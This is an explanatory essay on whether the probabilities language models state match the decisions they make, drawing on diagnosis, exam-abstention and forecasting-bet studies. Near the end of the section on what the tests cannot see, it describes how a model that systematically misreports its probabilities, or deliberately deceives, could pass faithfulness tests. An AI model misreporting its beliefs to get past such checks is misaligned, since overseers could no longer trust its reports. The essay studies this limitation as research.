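# Whether the probabilities language models state reflect what drives their decisions

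## What it means for a stated probability to be faithful

A large language model can estimate how likely something is and choose between courses of action. People tend to assume that the estimate explains the choice, for example that the model recommended a scan because it put the risk at 70%. That is right only if both replies come from the same assessment of the case. The number might instead be plausible text with little bearing on what the model would do.

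For example, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on medical diagnosis using short descriptions of patients. One might be a man between 50 and 69, in hospital, whose electrocardiogram shows a prolonged QRS duration (the electrical signal takes longer than normal to spread through the heart's main pumping chambers). The researchers ask the model for the probability that he has moderate or greater structural heart disease, given as two lines, "No" and "Yes", each with a number between 0 and 1. In a separate conversation that doesn't include the first, they repeat the description and ask whether the model can decide about this patient, and what it would decide if it had to. They record that reply as a diagnosis of disease, a diagnosis of no disease, or a deferral, meaning the model declined to diagnose.

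Suppose the model puts "Yes" at 0.30 and then diagnoses heart disease. What would show that the two replies share a source?

### From a probability to a decision

The 0.30 is a stated probability, the number a model gives when asked how likely something is. Research papers also call it an elicited or verbalised probability, or verbal confidence, though they mostly use the last term when the number is about whether the model's own answer is correct. The diagnosis is a decision, a choice among actions whose results depend on a fact the model does not know. In this case, that fact is whether the man is ill.

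Diagnosing a disease at 30% sounds like a contradiction. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, explains why it need not be one. An agent in this theory has a belief about the possible states of the world, and a utility for each pairing of an action with a state. For every action it multiplies the utility in each state by the probability of that state, adds the products, and takes the action with the highest total. With two states and a probability p of illness, the sum is short:

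expected utility of an action = p × (its utility if the man is ill) + (1 − p) × (its utility if he is healthy)

Suppose missing a sick patient does three times as much harm as a false alarm. If the man is ill with probability p, declaring him healthy does an average harm of 3p, and declaring him ill does 1 − p. Declaring him ill is therefore less harmful on average whenever p exceeds 0.25. This value is the decision threshold, the probability above which an agent should act, given the harm it assigns to each error. In general, the threshold equals the harm of a false positive divided by the sum of the harms of a false positive and a false negative. This agent is right to diagnose illness at 0.30. An agent that minds both errors equally has a threshold of 0.50 and should have declared the man healthy.

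A prompt can express the same decision threshold in several ways. Smolin and Wilder (2026) base their prompts in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* on one such equivalence. An agent that maximises expected utility will behave the same way whether it is told to act when the probability is above 33%, told to count false negatives twice as heavily as false positives, or offered a bet at 2:1 odds. A scoring rule that allows abstention also sets a threshold. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) award one point for a right answer, deduct λ points for a wrong one and give nothing for abstention. Answering with confidence c earns c − (1 − c)λ on average, so it is better than abstaining when c is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when the penalty is 1 and about 91% when it is 10.

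We can therefore learn very little from a single pair of replies, because nobody knows how much weight, if any, the model gives to its errors. Even a more obvious mismatch does not prove that a model has no belief about an event. Smolin and Wilder give the example of a model that calls an event 60% likely but turns down a bet on it at 2:1, forgoing an expected gain of 0.80 for every unit staked (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1). Their results suggest that the replies of weaker models can sometimes express one shared degree of belief on numerical scales that do not match, and people are inconsistent in similar ways.

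A stated probability is faithful if it agrees with what drives the model's decisions, whether or not it is accurate. Useful evidence of this has to come from many patients. Yamin and colleagues turn two conditions into formal tests. The model should diagnose disease more often as its stated probability rises, and its diagnoses should carry no information about who is ill that the stated probabilities lack. Stated probabilities that meet both conditions are candidates for faithfulness.

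### Why an accurate number can still mislead

Most research on stated probabilities has been about accuracy, particularly calibration. A model is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To compute the usual measure, expected calibration error, researchers sort cases into bins by stated probability, find the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps.

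Stated probabilities can be calibrated or faithful without being both. Yamin and colleagues point out that a decision maker can sincerely hold a wrong belief. For example, a model might overestimate every patient's risk by 20 percentage points, state those estimates, and base all its referrals on them. The stated probabilities would be badly calibrated, but they would still explain its referrals. A hospital that saw them could work out why too many patients were being sent for scans and correct the estimates.

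Stated probabilities can also be well calibrated but unfaithful, and the usual checks do not catch this. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) notes that on yes-or-no questions, a system that guesses at random and reports 50% every time has a calibration error of zero. Similarly, suppose that 100 of 200 patients are ill and a model states a 50% chance of illness for each of them. Its stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But if the same model diagnoses disease in 90 of the ill patients and 10 of the healthy ones, a patient it diagnoses has a 90% chance of being ill. The model's diagnoses therefore draw on information that its stated probabilities leave out. Recalibration cannot add that information, because it gives the same new number to every patient who had the same old one.

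A model might produce such reports by imitating a well-calibrated person without having that person's beliefs. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) describe this possibility in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, but thought it unlikely to explain their own results, because the model they trained had different strengths and weaknesses from people. Yamin and colleagues suggest that later rounds of training, which adjust a model towards preferred answers, may teach it to state systematically distorted probabilities while other quantities govern its decisions.

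Coherence is another separate property. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability theory, such as the rule that the chances of an event and of its opposite add up to one. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that language models' judgements often break such rules, in ways that resemble human errors. When they asked for the same judgement repeatedly, the answers varied, most widely for probabilities in the middle of the range. Neither finding settles whether stated probabilities are faithful, since someone whose probabilities do not quite add up may still act on each of them. But because answers vary, the 0.30 for the man in hospital is one draw from a range. In the diagnosis tasks of Yamin and colleagues, repeated requests about the same patient gave numbers with an average standard deviation of about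 0.10.

### How researchers came to ask about decisions

Early research took a language model's confidence from the probabilities it computes for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), not from numbers it stated. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) examined T5, BART and GPT-2 and found that their probabilities were poorly calibrated on question answering. Token probabilities are also flawed in principle as a measure of confidence, because a claim that can be phrased in many ways may get a low probability in each phrasing, however sure the model is of the claim.

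In 2022 Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words, using about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. Each came with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label equal to its average accuracy on that type of question. They then tested it on other types. On questions with several correct answers, the stated confidence differed from the actual accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 34 for token probabilities. Token probabilities did better on multiplication and division, where they were off by 9 points and the stated confidence by 19.

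Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. They also showed a model an answer it had produced, asked whether the answer was true, and measured the probability it assigned to the word "True". This self-assessment comes from the model's output probabilities, so it is not a stated probability in the sense used here. They also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. This ability partly generalized to new kinds of task, but the predictions were less well calibrated there.

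By 2023, widely used models had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies people prefer and tends to make token probabilities less well calibrated. Tian and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to state a probability usually gave better calibration than the models' own answer probabilities, estimated by sampling repeated answers. For GPT-4 on trivia questions, this reduced the calibration error from 0.078 to 0.024. On science exam questions, asking for one guess with a probability barely reduced the error (from 0.219 to 0.201), but asking for four guesses, each with a probability, reduced it to 0.056.

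*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results. Across five models, stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and accuracy on mathematics problems was far lower. The two results are compatible, because a stated number can improve on the alternative and still be much too high.

All this work scored numbers against the truth. In some of it, researchers used the numbers to separate sound answers from doubtful ones, but Wang and colleagues remark that the literature rarely tested whether models themselves use confidence to choose an action. That changed in late 2025 and in 2026. Yamin and colleagues credit Pal and colleagues with a 2025 test of whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs, though without a formal account of when the two should correspond. In *Causal Evidence that Language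 Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues note that these models have confidence signals and ask whether the models use them when deciding whether to answer or abstain.

### Asking people, and asking a program

Psychologists and economists have long faced a similar problem with people, and they address it mainly by paying them according to a proper scoring rule. This is a formula that sets the payment for a probability report once the outcome is known, so that people do best on average by reporting what they believe. Squared error is the standard example. If someone believes an event has probability b and reports r, the expected penalty is b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r², which simplifies to (r − b)² + b(1 − b). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when r equals b. A person who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30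 for reporting 100%. If the penalty is instead the absolute difference between report and outcome, which is not a proper scoring rule, the same person expects 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, and so has a reason to exaggerate.

The method assumes that a person prefers more money to less. Researchers cannot rely on a similar assumption for a language model, because its utility function is unknown, if it has one, and they have no credible way to pay it. They can still announce a scoring rule in the prompt, and Yamin and colleagues told models that squared error would determine their score. The probabilities stated by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved by about as much as they do between ordinary repetitions. Llama 4's moved by 0.22 (a root-mean-square difference), more than twice its usual spread of 0.10. An agent that reports one settled belief should give the same number with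 or without the announcement, so the shift is evidence against Llama 4's reports. The stability of the other two models is weaker evidence in favour of theirs, since a model that ignored the announcement would have looked equally stable.

Asking a person for a probability can change what the person then does, a problem experimenters call contamination. With a model, researchers can avoid this by making the second request in a fresh context window (the text the model can draw on when it replies), so that it has no record of its earlier answer. This also lets them give the model the same case many times and estimate how often it makes each choice, which is hardly possible with a doctor. Yamin and colleagues sampled 200 patient descriptions for each diagnosis task and repeated each five times.

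Researchers used this kind of separation before they took an interest in decisions. In one method from Xiong and colleagues, the model answers in one chat session and rates the answer in another, though the rating session contains the answer. Kumaran and colleagues do the same for verbal confidence, and measure it before the model has any option to abstain, so the option can't influence the number. In the diagnosis tasks, neither conversation contains the reply from the other.

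The drawback is that a model that reasons at length before replying may reason differently in the two conversations. Smolin and Wilder found that the beliefs they infer from a model's answers change appreciably as it reasons. Some of the disagreement between a stated probability and a decision may therefore arise because the model reasoned differently about the same patient each time.

Researchers disagree about what comparing stated probabilities with decisions can establish. Yamin and colleagues hold that a stated probability can represent a model's belief as long as a roughly rational agent with that belief could have made the same choices. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often state useful confidence but fail to act on it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, instead examine the network's internals, where they can trace whether the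 stated number comes from an assessment made along with the answer or one made only when the model is asked for it.

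## The view that a stated probability can stand for the model's belief, and the tests it must pass

Researchers cannot look up what a language model believes, and philosophers dispute whether it believes anything. Yamin and colleagues propose using data to test whether a roughly rational agent with the stated probabilities could have made the same decisions as the model. If so, they treat the probabilities as a useful measure of the model's internal state, since the probabilities then give a consistent account of how it decides.

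The tests don't assume how the model weighs a missed disease against a false alarm, so a diagnosis of disease at a stated probability of 0.30 doesn't by itself count against the view. But suppose the model must answer yes or no, and across many patients it often diagnoses disease at stated probabilities near 0.30 but seldom at 0.10 or 0.80. No fixed weighting of the two errors produces that pattern, because a model that diagnoses disease at a 30% risk should also do so at 80%.

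### Belief as what best explains behaviour

The idea that a match of this kind could be enough for belief comes from interpretationism, a position in philosophy. Smolin and Wilder take their version from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). On that version, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

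The position goes back to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett's claim that a system whose behaviour we predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". It also describes a program in a simulated town whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program invited the residents one by one and asked what activities they would like. Little besides that goal connects these conversations or explains why a party gradually took shape.

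Interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and doesn't require consciousness, sentience or intelligence, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* Someone who thinks belief requires more can still use the definition for a weaker, belief-like state that plays the same role in explaining behaviour. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models believe anything. In a post called *Do LLMs Have Beliefs*, Wilder defends describing models as having beliefs on practical grounds. We can usually predict people's behaviour well by describing their beliefs and desires, even though neuroscience describes the same people in other terms, and he expects that language models will need descriptions at several levels too.

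An interpretationist attributes beliefs to a system based on everything it does, not only the probabilities it states. A model could therefore have a belief in this sense and misreport it. If its stated probabilities fail the tests, that is evidence that they don't reflect its beliefs, but the model may still have beliefs that its other behaviour reveals.

### The "use" criterion

Other philosophers also look for beliefs inside the system. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat internal representations and dispositions to act as two separate matters, and argue that language models meet key conditions for representation under several philosophical theories. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when a pattern in a network's internal activity deserves to be called belief-like. They propose four criteria, each a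 matter of degree:

- **Accuracy:** the pattern mostly marks true statements as true, on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys logic and probability theory, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it.
- **Uniformity:** it takes the same form across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way an agent relies on a belief, to work out what to output.

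Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a probe has found a model's beliefs. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined probes, which are small classifiers, that other researchers had trained to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. The probes did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When the two philosophers added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

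Researchers test whether a model uses an internal pattern as a belief by changing the pattern and watching the output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella for the rain. If pushing its internal pattern for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it recommend a newspaper instead, the model was probably using that pattern as a belief. They admit that belief is harder to test this way than grammar, because the effect of a changed belief depends on the model's goal. When researchers change a model's representation of a noun from plural to singular, they know which verb form should follow.

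Yamin and colleagues present their tests as a way to apply the use criterion. The tests match the criterion only partly, because Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model. The tests address some of their concerns, because they need no payment, work for any set of preferences and draw on repeated decisions about many patients. But such tests can show only that the stated probability and the decision are consistent, and an intervention is needed to show that a single internal state produces both.

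Yamin and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary. Theirs works on models whose developers keep the internals private. It also doesn't need statements labelled true or false. Many probes do, and the labels add outside information to what is supposed to be a measure of the model's own belief.

### An agent with room for error

Exact expected utility maximisation would be too strict a standard, since a language model can give different decisions about the same patient. Yamin and colleagues use a looser one from economics, the perturbed utility maximiser, which is the formal version of a near-rational agent. This agent chooses how often to take each action. Write b for its belief, u(a, θ) for the utility of action a when the true state is θ, and λ(a) for the probability with which it takes action a. The expected utility of an action is then

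v(a) = Σ b(θ) × u(a, θ), summed over the states θ

and the agent picks the mix of actions λ that maximises

Σ λ(a) × v(a) − C(λ), with the sum taken over the actions a

The first part is the expected utility of the mix. C is the regulariser, a penalty that depends only on the mix. It has to be strictly convex, meaning the penalty for a blend of two different mixes is always smaller than the average of their separate penalties. This gives the agent exactly one best mix for every belief. Without the regulariser, the agent would put all its weight on the action with the highest expected utility.

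A common regulariser is C(λ) = Σ λ(a) ln λ(a). It is lowest when all actions are equally likely, so it penalises the agent for favouring some actions over others. The best mix then follows the softmax rule, which makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to the power v(a). For the agent that assigns a harm of 3 to a missed illness and 1 to a false alarm, diagnosing disease in a man with a 30% risk has an expected utility of −0.7, and declaring him healthy has −0.9. An exact maximiser would always diagnose disease, while the softmax agent does so 55% of the time. At a risk of 60%, the values are −0.4 and −1.8, and the softmax agent diagnoses disease 80% of the time. If both harms were ten times larger, the 55% would become 88%, because the regulariser would matter less relative to the harms.

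Other regularisers describe other departures from exact rationality. One penalises distance from a default mix of actions. If the default is to diagnose disease in 20% of patients, the same agent would diagnose the man with a 30% risk only 23% of the time. A model that training had made reluctant to diagnose might behave like this.

The definition requires utility to depend only on the action and the true state, so the patient's description can affect the decision only by changing the belief. Without this restriction there would be nothing to test, because whatever the model decided about a patient, a researcher could invent a utility for that patient that made the decision the best one.

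The restriction has a drawback, because doctors weigh errors differently for different people. A doctor might worry more about missing heart disease in a man of 40 than in a man of 90 with the same 30% risk. A model that did the same could report its beliefs honestly and still fail the test if age also carried information about illness that its stated probabilities had missed.

### The decision should add nothing to the number

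The first condition, sufficiency, is about patients who receive the same stated probability. A model making a diagnosis sees the description and never the outcome. A near-rational agent uses the description only to form a belief, and the belief then fixes its mix of actions. So among all the patients for whom it has the same belief, the ill and the healthy face the same chance of each action:

Pr(a | b, θ) = Pr(a | b)

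If the stated probability is the agent's belief, the same must hold with the stated probability in place of b. If it doesn't hold, no near-rational agent could have believed the stated probabilities and made those decisions, whatever its utility or regulariser.

Suppose a model states a 30% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have the disease. When asked separately to decide who has it, the model diagnoses 20 of the 30 patients who are ill and 10 of the 70 who are healthy.

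| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model diagnoses disease | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Model does not diagnose disease | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

As with the 200 patients described earlier, the stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated but leave out something that affects the model's decisions. An agent that judged every patient to have a 30% risk would diagnose ill and healthy patients at the same rate, and about 9 of its 30 diagnoses would be of ill patients. This model diagnoses 67% of the ill and 14% of the healthy.

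One way to measure the gap is to see how much knowing the decision improves a prediction of the outcome. Someone who knows only the stated probability predicts 0.30 for every patient, with an average squared error of 0.21. Someone who also knows the decision can predict 0.67 for patients with a diagnosis (20 of 30) and 0.14 for the others (10 of 70), which reduces the average squared error by 27%, to about 0.152. Yamin and colleagues report this kind of reduction alongside conditional mutual information, which measures how much the decision reduces uncertainty about the outcome once the stated probability is known. In this example uncertainty, measured as entropy, falls from 0.61 to 0.48 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), so the conditional mutual information is 0.13 nats. It is zero only if the decision adds no information about the outcome beyond the stated probability.

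An unusual attitude to risk would not explain a failure of sufficiency. People tend to overweight small probabilities and to dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky describe in prospect theory. Yamin and colleagues show that sufficiency still holds for a near-rational agent with these tendencies. The distortions apply to the agent's belief, so two patients about whom it holds the same belief still get the same treatment.

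### Choices should move with the number

The second condition compares patients with different stated probabilities. If a near-rational agent uses one mix of actions, q, for patients with belief b and another, q′, for patients with belief b′, each mix is the best available for its own belief. Swapping the two therefore cannot raise the agent's combined score. The swap also leaves the combined cost unchanged, because the same two mixes are in use, so it cannot raise the combined expected utility. The same argument covers any number of beliefs, with the mixes passed round in a circle, which is why the condition is called cyclic monotonicity.

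With only two states, ill and healthy, the condition becomes much simpler. Write p for the probability of illness, and d(a) for how much better action a turns out if the patient is ill than if he is healthy. The expected utility of each action is then a straight line in p with slope d(a). The swapping argument reduces to a rule about a single weighted average,

m(p) = Σ q(a) × d(a)

where q(a) is how often the agent takes action a at probability p. This average must never fall as p rises. If the only actions are "yes" and "no", the rule just means that the share of "yes" has to move in one direction. If deferral is also possible, "yes" can become rarer at a higher probability without breaking the rule.

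Nobody knows the weights d(a) for a language model, so Yamin and colleagues estimate them. They sort the cases into five bins by stated probability and calculate the share of each action in each bin. They then use a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear goal and linear constraints, to find the weights that make the smallest rise in m between neighbouring bins as large as possible, ignoring neighbours with identical shares. One action must have weight 0, another must have weight 1, and the rest must be between them. Without this scaling, doubling the weights would double the result, and giving every action the same weight would make m constant. With three actions there are six ways to assign the 0 and the 1, and the researchers keep the best result. This result, called the monotonicity margin, runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if every allowed set of weights makes m fall between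 at least one pair of neighbouring bins.

Here is a smaller case with three bins. The last column uses the best weights, which are 0.8 for "yes", 1 for deferral and 0 for "no".

| Stated probability | Yes | Defer | No | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| High | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

With these weights, m rises by 0.26 at both steps, so the margin is 0.26. It rises at the last step even though "yes" falls from 30% to 25%, because "no" almost disappears and most of those cases go to deferral. A higher weight on "yes" would make the second rise smaller, and a lower weight would make the first smaller.

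The weights describe an agent that sees more to gain from deferral than from its own diagnosis when a patient is ill, perhaps because a doctor would then take over. More conventional weights of 1 for "yes", 0.5 for deferral and 0 for "no" also fit the same choices, but by a smaller margin, with rises of 0.25 and 0.10. By contrast, if the model could only answer yes or no, and "yes" made up 20%, 50% and then 30% of its answers, the margin would be −0.20.

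In the first version of their paper, Yamin and colleagues used a stricter test that compared two actions at a time. It relied on the extra assumption that the ratio between the shares of two actions doesn't depend on what other actions are available. Softmax agents satisfy this assumption, but many near-rational agents do not. The three-bin example would have failed the stricter test because, with the "no" answers set aside, the share of "yes" rises from 25% to 43% and then falls to 26%. The later test doesn't penalise a model for this pattern, which a near-rational agent could produce.

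### Why no third condition is needed

Yamin and colleagues prove that researchers who see only a model's outputs, and assume nothing about its utility, have no further rule of near-rational choice to test once its decisions satisfy sufficiency and cyclic monotonicity. A near-rational agent that believed the stated probabilities could have produced a given joint distribution of stated probabilities, outcomes and decisions if and only if the decisions meet both conditions.

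The arguments above show that every such agent meets the two conditions. To prove the converse, the researchers construct an agent. When choices are cyclically monotone, a theorem by R. Tyrrell Rockafellar guarantees a convex function whose slopes match the observed shares of each action. From this function they derive a regulariser that makes the observed mix the best one at every stated probability. They then give the agent the stated probabilities as its beliefs and let it act at the observed rates. Sufficiency ensures that the agent's decisions match the model's among ill patients and among healthy patients separately, as well as overall.

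The theorem relaxes the definition slightly by requiring the regulariser it constructs to be convex, but not strictly convex. A strictly convex regulariser would require m to rise every time the agent changed its mix. The relaxed version allows two bins to have different mixes and the same m, which may happen in real data, as it would if the agent were indifferent between the two mixes. It also admits the ordinary expected utility maximiser, whose regulariser is zero everywhere and who may choose any mix when the probability is exactly at its threshold.

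The last restriction is that the relative merits of at least two actions must depend on whether the patient is ill. Otherwise, any set of decisions would be consistent with an agent that didn't care what happened.

### What the tests cannot see

Yamin and colleagues say that passing the tests is closer to failing to disprove that the model holds its stated probabilities than to proving that it does. Their example is an agent that states random numbers and acts at random. It satisfies sufficiency, because its decisions carry no information about anyone's health. It also doesn't clearly fail the second condition, because apart from chance differences, it takes each action as often at one stated probability as at another, so m neither rises nor falls. Only a margin clearly above zero distinguishes a model from this agent.

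A barely positive margin is weak evidence because the search for weights is flexible enough to produce one by chance. If decisions were unrelated to the stated probabilities and the bins differed only by chance, a test with three actions and three bins would almost always give a positive margin. With three actions and five bins, the margin would be positive about one time in six, and with two actions and five bins, about one time in sixty. The size of the margin and its confidence interval therefore matter more than its sign.

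A stated probability can also pass the sufficiency test even if the model ignores it when choosing. The model's decision can contain no more information about the outcome than the patient's description does. If the stated probability captured everything relevant in the description, the decision could therefore add nothing to it.

The tests can also miss systematic misreporting. A model that halved every probability before stating it, saying 0.30 when it believed 0.60, would pass both tests as easily as a truthful one, because patients with equal probabilities would still have equal ones and their order would not change. If it diagnosed disease whenever its real belief was above 0.50, its decisions would change at a stated probability of 0.25. A researcher would conclude that it treats a missed illness as three times as bad as a false alarm, when it treats them as equally bad. Even a model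 that diagnosed disease less often as its stated probability rose could pass, because the search may give "no" the higher weight. The fitted weights would reveal that reversal, but not the halving. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass the tests through deliberate deception.

A failure is stronger evidence than a pass, but it doesn't always mean that the number and the decision come from different assessments. The proof of sufficiency assumes that the stated probability equals the belief exactly, but models give somewhat different numbers when asked twice. Suppose a model's belief is 0.20 for some patients and 0.40 for others, and it sometimes rounds both to 0.30. Among the patients given 0.30, those for whom the model's belief is 0.40 will be ill more often, and the model will diagnose them more often. The decision then helps predict illness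 even when the stated probability is known, although both come from the same belief.

Noise of this kind may account for some of the sufficiency failures in Yamin and colleagues' diagnosis tasks, where every combination of model and task failed sufficiency to some degree and only one clearly failed monotonicity. To deal with the problem, Smolin and Wilder treat each reply as a noisy measurement and infer a latent belief from many replies about the same case.

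## The view that models do not act on the confidence they state

Sufficiency and cyclic monotonicity allow a model to have any preferences, so neither condition can show whether a model's decisions fit its stated probabilities when it has been told the stakes. Two groups tested this by telling models what each outcome was worth and comparing their decisions with the probabilities they gave. Wang and colleagues let models decline to answer exam questions, and Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, had them bet on future events. Both groups found that models often made decisions that did not fit their stated probabilities.

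### A penalty for wrong answers

In their RiskEval test, Wang and colleagues give a model an exam question and a scoring rule: 1 point for a right answer, a penalty of L points for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The model either answers and states its confidence in that answer as a number, or replies "ABSTAIN". The prompt gives the value of L, which ranged from 0.1 to 100, but leaves the model to work out how confident it should be before answering.

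Suppose L is 10 and the model states a confidence of 0.6. The threshold, L/(1 + L), is 10/11, or about 0.909. Answering has an expected payoff of 0.6 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, so the model should abstain. If it answers anyway, its regret is the 3.4 points it loses on average. Regret grows with the penalty, so the researchers divide it by 1 + L to make regret comparable across penalties. The normalised regret here is 3.4/11, or about 0.309, which equals the threshold minus the stated confidence.

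Regret depends on the model's stated confidence, not on whether its answers are right, so an overconfident model can have low regret and a very poor score. The researchers therefore also report the actual score, again divided by 1 + L. A third measure, policy consistency, is the share of questions on which the model's decision matches the one implied by its stated confidence and the threshold.

They tested ten models:

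- **Closed models:** GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash.
- **Open models:** Llama-4-Maverick, Gemma-3n and DeepSeek-V3.2.
- **Open models that reason at length before replying:** DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next-Thinking.

The questions came from three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has very difficult expert-level questions, GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. The researchers used all of GPQA Diamond and 128 questions from each of the others at every penalty.

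### The models kept answering

Raising the penalty barely changed how often the models abstained. They seldom did, even at penalties where, given their stated confidence, they should have abstained on most questions. Their average stated confidence also stayed about the same.

The models' decisions should have changed with the penalty, but their confidence was right to stay steady, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. Wang and colleagues present this stability as a lack of cost-awareness in their abstract, but in their detailed results they call it desirable, which is the better description.

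The table shows average results for three of the models at penalties of 10 or more. The last column is the score each model would have had if the researchers had applied the threshold rule to its answers, keeping only those with high enough stated confidence.

| Benchmark and model | Calibration error | Policy consistency | Score with its own decisions | Score with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
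| HLE, GPT-5-mini | 0.580 | 0.256 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| HLE, Llama-4-Maverick | 0.786 | 0.274 | −0.842 | −0.185 |
| HLE, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.741 | 0.181 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| GPQA, GPT-5-mini | 0.089 | 0.160 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPQA, Llama-4-Maverick | 0.202 | 0.163 | −0.288 | −0.020 |
| GPQA, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.130 | 0.241 | −0.178 | −0.001 |

GPT-5-mini's decisions agreed with its stated confidence on only about a quarter of the HLE questions, and following the rule would have prevented most of its losses. Wang and colleagues conclude from results like these that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to use it to make good decisions.

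The HLE scores support only part of that conclusion. These three models' stated confidence was badly calibrated on HLE, with errors of 58 to 79 percentage points. The rule helps there because it makes the models answer less often. Abstaining on every question, which ignores stated confidence altogether, would have scored 0, higher than the rule scored with any of the ten models.

GPQA is a better test because poor calibration cannot explain GPT-5-mini's decisions there. The model's calibration error was below 0.09, yet its decisions agreed with its stated confidence on only 16% of questions at high penalties. This is good evidence that models ignored large penalties, but little evidence that they wasted valuable information by doing so, because the rule beat constant abstention by just 0.007.

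On GSM8K, acting against its stated confidence could even improve a model's score. At high penalties, GPT-5-nano's decisions agreed with its stated confidence only 2% of the time, but it scored 0.005, compared with the 0.002 it would have scored by following the rule. It was right more often than its average stated confidence of 81% suggested, so following the rule would have meant giving up too many right answers.

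Policy consistency was high at penalties up to 5 and dropped abruptly at 10 and above. Wang and colleagues describe this as a move into unstable behaviour, but a model that never changed its behaviour would produce the same drop. If it answered every question and always stated 85% confidence, its decisions would agree with the threshold at every penalty up to about 5.7 and at none above that.

### Whether the prompt is to blame

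The standard RiskEval prompt mentions abstention only in the scoring rule, then tells the model to provide its best answer. Some models may have answered just because they were following that instruction. However, abstention rates, regret and policy consistency barely changed with another prompt that told models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if they were not confident enough.

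This makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, and so does having the model state its confidence in the same reply as its answer. The two should be easier to reconcile there than in the diagnosis tasks, where they come from separate conversations. Wang and colleagues suspect that models have a deep-seated tendency to answer, which current training methods and leaderboards have done nothing to remove.

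However, with the second prompt, the model still had to convert a penalty into a threshold. When Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold, models followed it, although one needed a reworded prompt. Some of the failure in RiskEval may therefore come from models not working out that a 10-point penalty for a wrong answer means they should answer only if they are more than 91% sure.

The models may also have ignored the announced points, since their scores had no consequences for them. A model whose only goal was to supply an answer would answer every question, however low its confidence. It would also pass the sufficiency test, because a decision that never varies adds no information about the outcome. Researchers can tell whether such a model uses its confidence only on a task where its choices vary from one question to the next.

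### Bets on future events

Pal and colleagues used a task of this kind, in which models had to choose a side. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. All the questions opened after the models' training data ended. The researchers obtained each model's probability both by asking it to state a number and by reading the probabilities it computed for the answers "T" and "F". They then showed the model the crowd's forecast as a market price, gave it an imaginary $100 and told it to bet according to its own estimate.

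One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The market price implied a 45.4% chance. A model that estimates the chance at 55.4% should bet on "Yes", because the price is below its estimate, while a model that estimates it at 40% should bet on "No".

The right amount depends on the goal in the prompt. To maximise expected money, the model should bet everything on the favourable side. The other goal was logarithmic utility, under which each additional dollar matters less the more money one has. The best bet is then given by the Kelly criterion. If the model's probability p is above the market price m, it should bet this share of its money on "Yes":

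(p − m)/(1 − m)

In the revenue example the share is 0.100/0.546, so the model should bet $18.30.

The models often failed even to bet on the side their own probabilities favoured. Across both goals and both ways of measuring probability, no model picked that side more than 79% of the time. In many of these conditions, the GPT models picked the other side more than half the time. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the right amount than a bet of zero would have been.

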